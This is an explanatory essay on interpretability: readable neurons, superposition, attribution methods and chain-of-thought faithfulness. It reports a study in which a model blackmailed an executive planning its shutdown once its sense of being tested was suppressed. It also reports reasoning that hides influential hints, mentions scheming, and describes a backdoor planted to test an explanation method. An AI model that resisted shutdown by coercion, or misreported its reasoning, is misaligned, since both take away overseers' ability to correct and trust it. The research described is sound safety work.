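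Their networks were tiny, and it is unclear how often the problem occurs in a language model. But Ameisen and colleagues got different graphs for the same prompt when they changed the kind of transcoder. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered a single layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced all of them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Copenhagen and Denmark features seem to reinforce each other from layer to layer, and if they do, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

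Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Two graphs that both predict what happens when someone suppresses the Denmark features are equally useful for that prediction. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations that let people predict and control a model may be enough, even if they are not unique. Two incompatible reasons that pass the same tests are a bigger problem for someone who wants to know why the model produced an output.

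### Should researchers aim for less?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey and colleagues, divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. It lists unsolved problems at every stage. Researchers do not agree on what the parts should be. They often describe a part from the texts that activate it most strongly, which can make the description too simple. They also have few realistic networks with already known workings on which to test their methods. Attribution graphs, which appeared soon afterwards, offered a new way to connect the parts but did not solve these problems.

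In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why complete reverse engineering is no longer its main goal. The team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and argued that researchers can easily convince themselves that they understand a model without an outside measure of success. Models had also become capable enough to show some of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about, so there was more to study directly. The team now prefers to start from a practical safety problem, choose a task on which it can measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

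Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on the dictionary for GPT-4, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thought researchers were making real progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. He argued that detailed understanding is most valuable when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, such as when it behaves well but may be scheming.

Gurnee and colleagues later studied a case of this kind. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it did not do so in any of 180 runs. The lens detected the words "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it mentioned that the scenario might be a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Nanda is cautious about this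 result because removing the vectors may simply have prevented the model from writing such words in its reasoning, which would itself change what it did next.

The experiment gives some support to both sides. As Gao argued, looking inside the model revealed something that could not be seen from its good behaviour alone. But the researchers found it using only a list of words and a way to remove some of them, without a complete account of the model. Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that other methods then have to check, and he wanted to try it on Google's Gemini models. A team that works this way may discover that a model internally represents a situation as a possible test, yet be unable to say what most of the model's parts do.

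## Can single neurons be read after all?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to replace a network's neurons with a learned dictionary of features, because most neurons in language models had looked too muddled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this step is mostly unnecessary. He thinks people can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and previously studied neurons at OpenAI, where he produced some of the evidence he now rejects.

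If he is right, a model with published weights is closer to decomposable than work with dictionaries had suggested. A reader could label the parts the model itself computes with, instead of the entries in an imperfect copy. Over the next six weeks, other researchers tested parts of the claim, and several disputed how much follows from it.

### The cat, the car and the V

InceptionV1 is a network from 2014 that recognises objects in photographs. One of its neurons, 4e:55, became famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition, meaning that the network supposedly had too few neurons and so used one to represent two unrelated things.

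*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese trade publication Leiphone, describes the new reading, in which the neuron detects a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share with foxes' faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels push its activation in the opposite direction.

The original mistake came partly from the tools. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers had a program adjust an artificial image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the program produce images that activated the network more as real photographs do, and also looked for what suppressed the neuron most.

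Cammarata also withdraws a second example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons and stored there for later use. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit with that structure. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera, which can be a car as well as a dog.

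The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the worst, with almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata blames weak tools and the network's design. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the design, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

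A harsher test, which Leiphone describes, cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the 10 neurons covered a broader but still recognisable category, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. This is weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis than it looks, because the hypothesis does not clearly predict unreadable mixtures of features in that layer. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed features together only when the features were rare, and nearly every photograph contains curves.

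There is also contrary evidence from AlexNet, another early image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions in which a network's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons reflected the network's function less completely and were harder to understand. Both findings may be correct, since Cammarata's case depends on newer designs being cleaner, and he also gets messy deep layers when he retrains InceptionV1 with its original design.

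### How a neuron might acquire several meanings

Some neurons in modern models still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's range grows during training by building on what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that the network had combined a spelling and a phrase at random.

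Under superposition, knowing one of a neuron's meanings gives no clue to the others, because the network could have combined features in many other ways almost as well. If a neuron instead gains meanings by branching, each new meaning is a step away from an earlier one, so knowing one may help a reader find the others.

An inventive person can find a link between almost any two things. If 4e:55 had responded to cats and bicycles, somebody might have linked them through whiskers and spokes. Researchers can test a proposed link against the training history by saving copies of the network as it learns and checking whether "diy" really came between "iy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

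### What counts as one job?

For language models, he contrasts his results with two from 2023. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater graded the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

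His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave very different numbers. Roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A neuron's activation has two poles, positive and negative. Both matter because neurons in many recent models multiply two sums together. One sum, the gate, first goes through a curve that leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. If the gate's sum is 3, the curve turns it into 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if the other sum is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2. The neuron is strongly active in both cases but has opposite effects on the residual stream, so it may have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

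Counting poles rather than whole neurons therefore makes neurons look easier to interpret. Neuron 4e:55 would count as two interpretable poles, one for V shapes and one for round shapes, though a strict judge might call it one neuron with two functions. The 2023 studies also used other models, weaker tools and different standards of success. The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects all of these changes, and the two figures alone don't show how much of it is due to the models.

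Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent depends on the threshold for weak activations. His example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If its activation is 10 for the ship, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines, a threshold of 5 leaves only the ship, while a threshold of 1 leaves all three related subjects. The type of threshold matters too. If the ship is very rare in the text, a rule that takes the top thousandth of all activations may include the steam engines, while a rule that takes everything above half the maximum will not.

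People can also disagree about what counts as one job. Responding to two closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. A tool can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs until researchers noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text, so it missed the connection.

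Cammarata estimates that about 97 per cent of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations, though these samples were small. He included an overall number partly because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

### Removing the weak activations

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

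In each layer, the experts that receive a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the real text, rose by 2.9 per cent. For example, a loss of 2.0, which means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.5 per cent, would rise to about 2.06, and that probability would fall to 12.8 per cent.

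Tigges and colleagues call the damage modest compared with the intact model. But average loss can understate damage, and much of the damage from GPT-4's dictionary had already been missed because of a reassuring score. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive values produced when both of a neuron's sums are negative. This suggests that the cut had harmed reasoning more than the average loss shows.

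The result indicates which activations a reader can mostly ignore, but it doesn't establish that anyone can read the rest. The researchers therefore also traced each strong activation back to the earlier neurons that caused it and forward to the later neurons that used it. They grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the others had only a few. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

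### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of a neuron may sound convincing and still be wrong. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then tested what another model could do when given only a description.

In the detection test, the judge had to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. This comparison is easy because most random passages have nothing to do with ships, so a judge with the vague description "boats" could probably pick out the passages that activate the *Titanic* neuron. Passages about other shipwrecks would test whether the description was precise.

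The figure would also mean less in a search through ordinary text. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of those passages and 95 per cent of the rest. It would find 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flag 4,995 others, so the neuron would fire in only about one in fifty of the flagged passages.

The simulation test is more demanding. The judge had to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it was high, and the researchers measured how much of the harm from ablating the neuron these predictions could undo. The score is

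(loss without the neuron − loss with the simulated neuron) / (largest reduction in loss that was possible)

A score of 0 means that the simulation was no better than switching the neuron off. The average was 73 per cent. The score is measured against the most that could be reversed, which may be less than the whole increase in loss caused by switching the neuron off. If that increase was 10 units and at most 8 could be reversed, a simulation that reversed 5.8 would score 73 per cent, although it had reversed only 58 per cent of the increase.

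The judge could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons, because a list of the topics of known examples would be less likely to help anyone write text that activates the neurons more than all of them do.

The researchers acknowledge that the tests share a limitation, because the descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's range, which account for most of its influence. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

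### What a neuron adds to the output

Both Goodfire studies are about what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, focus on the effect a neuron has when it fires. An active neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which converts them into the words they make more likely.

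One neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in the model's output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, because the two subjects are unrelated. An automatic description of what activates it did not mention the name, so a reader who looked only at the inputs would have missed a simple account of what the neuron does.

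In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This figure would not include a neuron that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, because it never adds both together. The lens is also limited to its vocabulary, so it may miss some of the vectors' effects.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That would make labels more useful, since a reader would not need to learn a new set of meanings for every layer.

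Third, they found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so the fact was not stored in any one of them. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. The same was true of Hinton and colleagues' network for reading words, so a computation can evidently be distributed over readable parts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons by what activated them and what they added, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In Google DeepMind's experiment, autoencoder latents had also done worse than a trained probe. Unlike latents, neurons need no second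 network, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

### A smaller share, a longer list

The figure of 92.2 per cent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November by a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent.

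Six of the models used a mixture of experts. The other 17 were dense, meaning every token goes through all the neurons. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
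|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Someone who wants to know why a model chose a word has to deal with the number of neurons involved, whatever percentage of the total they make up. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma had a perfect label, a person reading one label per second would need more than three days to read the list for a single token. Many of those neurons probably do routine work that a reader could skip, but the count does not show which ones.

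The group also corrects the original figure of 7.8 per cent upwards. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, every token also goes through a shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact and did not count. If that expert has 512 neurons, their rule keeps 832 out of 4,608 neurons, or about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12 per cent was enough to stay within the same loss, so the model is still sparse.

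Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model can also look selective because the router limits which tokens reach them. If a router sent an expert only numbers, every neuron in that expert would look like a number neuron, even one that would respond to any token. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

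The group counted neurons without labelling them, so none of this tests whether 90 per cent of poles have a single function. The group plans a labelling study next.

### Which texts did the neurons see?

The quality of a neuron's description depends on the texts used to produce it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. Safety researchers mainly want to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has seen, where a description that fits familiar text may fail.

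The post lists kinds of text that would make good tests, including patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, random words, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, developers' instructions to their models, and jailbreaks. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If a neuron labelled "Colorado" fires on a passage about Denver, the reader learns nothing new about the passage from the label.

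The detection test does not meet this standard, because the judge compared passages that activated the neuron with random ones. The new texts that pushed neurons beyond their previous maximum come closer because they were not in the collection, but somebody wrote them to fit the description. A jailbreak might activate the same neuron for reasons that the description omits.

### Where might the crowding be?

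A network with readable neurons could still have superposition. A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two neurons might store two features as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so neither can be labeled with just one. But the directions are perpendicular, so the network can recover each feature without interference.

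Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, at least in a well-trained model that is using nearly all its capacity.

Part of her argument is that the residual stream has much more to hold than any single MLP layer, because all the layers share it. In the original transformer, the six decoder layers had 12,288 neurons in total, and each neuron added its own vector to a stream only 512 numbers wide, so those vectors could not all be perpendicular. Each MLP layer had 2,048 neurons for its own work, so there was less need to pack features together.

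She also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A neuron can remove a little interference from the residual stream when it applies its curve to a sum, but not if the neurons are themselves full of interference. A network could use some of its parts to correct the errors, but she doubts that this would be worthwhile. Finally, she cites a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. Most of this is reasoning about what an efficient network would do, and she presents it as her current belief. Her view reconciles Cammarata's findings with the case for superposition better than the stronger statements from either side do.

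Crowding in the residual stream would still make the weights between neurons hard to interpret, because neurons affect each other through the stream. Suppose one neuron adds (1, 0) to the stream when a text mentions Lake Tanganyika, and a later neuron detects credit scoring by taking the stream's dot product with (−0.5, 0.87). The two subjects almost never occur together, and the weight between the neurons is −0.5 only because too many directions share too few dimensions. Someone reading the weight could mistake it for a sign that the lake counts against credit scoring.

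Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights and define them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their paper, from Anthropic, came out two months before Cammarata's essay and still describes neurons as polysemantic, but their warning applies even if he is right about neurons. Even when two components are labelled accurately, a large weight between them can suggest a function that does not exist. To read a network like a computer program, one would need to separate these weights from the ones that matter. The researchers are working on this in a single-layer transformer.

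### Readable parts and an understood whole

Some early responses to Cammarata's essay were ecstatic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, mentions a researcher who called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of top models, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

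The claim that single neurons can be read is harder to dismiss as a hunch now that Tigges and colleagues have published tests with baselines, and Shone and Dunlap have reached similar conclusions by another route. Those tests do not answer Hilton's objection. His 0.01 per cent is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent because Cammarata counts neurons whose function he can name, while Hilton is talking about the workings of entire models. Two layers with 10,000 neurons each have 100 million possible connections between them, and labelling all 20,000 neurons correctly would not reveal which connections produce a given answer.

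The detection and simulation scores evaluate one neuron at a time. A test of the whole model would replace all the neurons with simulations at once and check whether the model still gave the same answers. When Ameisen and colleagues did something similar with transcoders, the replacement often disagreed with the original model. Errors that do little harm in a single neuron can accumulate over many layers. The ablation results come closer to a whole-model test because they cover every layer together, but they only narrow down which neurons a reader would have to explain.

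Cammarata's one claim about an entire network is that his improved InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. But that network classifies photographs, and a feeling of understanding is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. He is more careful about language models. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

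Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its cause. A few neurons with reliable labels could be useful for this work even if the rest of the model remained unexplained.

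## Do explanations from outside the model, or in its own words, make it transparent?

Most people who want to know why a model gave an answer cannot inspect its neurons or features. They can instead experiment with its inputs, as Ashby's engineer did with his sealed box, or ask a language model to write down its reasons. Either method gives them an account of the decision, but the account helps them understand the model only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed.

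### Changing the sentence and watching the translation

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) introduces SOCRAT, a method for explaining systems that turn one sentence into another. The user only has to send sentences to the system and collect its outputs.

SOCRAT begins by making variations of the source sentence. A separate network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, shifts the numbers at random, and turns them back into words. It changed "Students said they looked forward to his class" into "Some students said they really went to his class" and, with larger shifts, into "Producers said they looked forward to his cities".

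The system under study then translates about a hundred of these variations. For each word of the original translation, SOCRAT fits a formula that predicts whether the word will appear again:

P(target word appears) = σ(θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if source word i is still in the sentence and 0 if not, θᵢ measures how much the target word depends on it, and σ is the sigmoid. Suppose a system translates "Le chien noir dort", and the fitted θ values for "dog" are 3 for "chien", −1 for "le", 0.2 for "noir" and −0.2 for "dort". With all four words present, the sum is 2 and "dog" has a probability of 0.88. Without "chien", the sum is −1 and the probability falls to 0.27.

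The θ values connect every source word to every target word, which makes a dense graph. The last step splits the graph into chunks so that the lost connections are as weak as possible, allowing for the uncertainty of estimates from so few sentences.

The researchers tested the method by planting a fault in a translation network. They took about 6,000 sentence pairs in which the French used the informal "tu", added "However" to the start of the English, and mixed these with a million pairs that did not contain the word. The trained network translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and SOCRAT found a strong dependency between "However" and the informal French words. When the researchers deleted "However", the network switched to formal French. SOCRAT also found a suspicious link in Microsoft's Azure service between the English word "charming" and the feminine "danseuse"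 (a female dancer).

### The same method on a person

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied SOCRAT to three English-to-German translators: the Azure service, a neural network of their own, and a native German speaker. All three translated the sentence about the students differently, but the graphs mostly grouped the words around the same two phrases. The dependencies were stronger for the human translator, possibly because they translated each variation with the others in mind.

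SOCRAT records how outputs vary with inputs, so any two mechanisms that respond alike to the hundred variations get the same graph. The graph therefore doesn't describe how the network works, just as it wouldn't describe the translator's brain. It gives a limited decision rationale by showing which source words a target word depended on. It could have shown which Estonian word led to "silver thread", but not how the network came to misread that word.

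### LIME and SHAP

SOCRAT extends an idea from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME deletes random words from a text, or greys out patches of a photograph, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is very irregular even near the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling makes the explanation uncertain.

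*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Suppose a model gives an average applicant a score of 0.3 and a particular applicant 0.8. Learning her income first raises the expected score to 0.5, and learning her job then raises it to 0.8. In the other order, her job raises it to 0.4 and her income to 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, income adds 0.3 and the job adds 0.2. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the contributions and the average score add up to the prediction. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the division is unique only once somebody has decided what the model would predict with an input unknown. A common shortcut is to treat the inputs as independent. For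 the flats that all had 25 square metres per room, this would mean running the model on a flat of 75 square metres with one room.

### Can an explanation be worse than none?

A false explanation can be worse than none, because people may act on it without realizing that they lack a true one. This is one reason Rudin prefers readable models to explained black boxes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a road sign. If the car's written explanation reports no obstacles ahead, engineers will look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

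An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much can depend on whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. If the explanations had wrongly highlighted the animals' fur, the students might well have trusted the classifier more, and they could not have told from the pictures alone that the explanations were wrong.

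### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for many questions, SHAP's properties do not protect users from such mistakes. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline cases. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, the contribution it gives each input depends only on that input's function.

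Suppose a model's score depends only on income. The baseline applicant earns €20,000 and scores 0.3, while the applicant in question earns €40,000 and scores 0.7. Any complete method must attribute the difference of 0.4 to her income. Above €40,000, the score might keep rising, or it might already be falling after a peak at €35,000. The attribution is the same in both cases, so she cannot learn from it whether earning more would raise her score.

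Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs. Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether the score is falling. If the rule detects falling scores at least 90 per cent of the time for every model, then for some models with rising scores it gives a false alarm about 90 per cent of the time or more. In the worst case, the rule is therefore no better than guessing.

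The theorem requires that the input can vary around the case in question and that the baseline includes values further away. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear. For very small changes to an input, the plain gradient gives the right answer.

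A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling which way to change an input, or whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did well on images.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it never declares a tie. In their example of a credit model, income was the top factor in about half of 20 training runs, and the ratio of debt to income was the top factor in the rest. Averaging over many models solves this but produces ties. The result matters more to a lender who wants to say which factor drives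 risk in general than to an applicant refused by one particular model, because the applicant needs a faithful account of that model.

### Asking the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding on the question and then running the model on many altered inputs. The EU's Court of Justice suggested something similar for the customer who was refused a phone contract.

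In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach for language models. An AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt to test possible causes, and samples new responses. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30. The original names had evidently misled the model, and the agent found this without reading the model's activations. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

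Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools for reading a model's activations would help another AI agent predict the effect of such edits. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, so the result may not extend to other tasks. The agents also could not use the tools to change activations, which would have been closer to running the experiment itself.

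Experiments from outside can thus show, with good evidence, what in the prompt made a difference. They do not reveal how the names "max" and "min" interfered with Gemma's arithmetic, and they cover only the edits somebody tried.

### Reasons in the model's own words

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The text looks like a record of the computation, and people often use it as one. Barez and colleagues used a language model to review 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and it classified 21.7 per cent of them as relying on the text to reflect a model's real reasoning. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40 per cent.

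Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of how it reached an answer with what it computed internally. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic's attribution graphs showed that it partly used stored patterns for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

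An easier test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put worked examples of multiple-choice questions in the prompt and reordered their options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave arguments for the chosen option.

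Two years later, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39 per cent of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve open models and found rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its rate, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

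| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list it as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Somebody took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the text. The table uses verdicts from one language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure, which accepted certain keywords as sufficient, put the professor's hint at 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous and the model may have been an updated version. So no single number describes how faithful a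 model's reasoning is, although every model in the study sometimes left out influential hints.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in only 28.6 per cent. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Is an omission a falsehood?

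A written explanation can leave out a cause and still be accurate about the causes it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A network computes along many paths at once, so any account of a few paragraphs has to leave some of them out.

They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, the answer then changed in over 20 per cent of cases, and in one it changed in 60 per cent. In those cases the text had contributed to the answer, although it did not mention the hint. They also had models answer each question many times. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention a professor's hint was close to 90 per cent. More attempts made little difference when the hints were in the question's tags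 or in visual markings.

The experiment with three dots is good evidence that an omission does not make a text irrelevant. The repeated attempts are less reassuring. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but a user who read only one response would see no mention of the hint 87 per cent of the time. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations also matters less when the missing item decided the answer. For example, a refusal letter that omits the decisive reason is of little use to the applicant, even if the other reasons it gives are true.

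### Evidence without a full record

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. A language model rereads its own text as it writes, so it can keep the intermediate results of a long calculation in the text instead of in its activations. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to do well. It also cites evidence that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, in which case the later steps mostly play no part in producing that answer.

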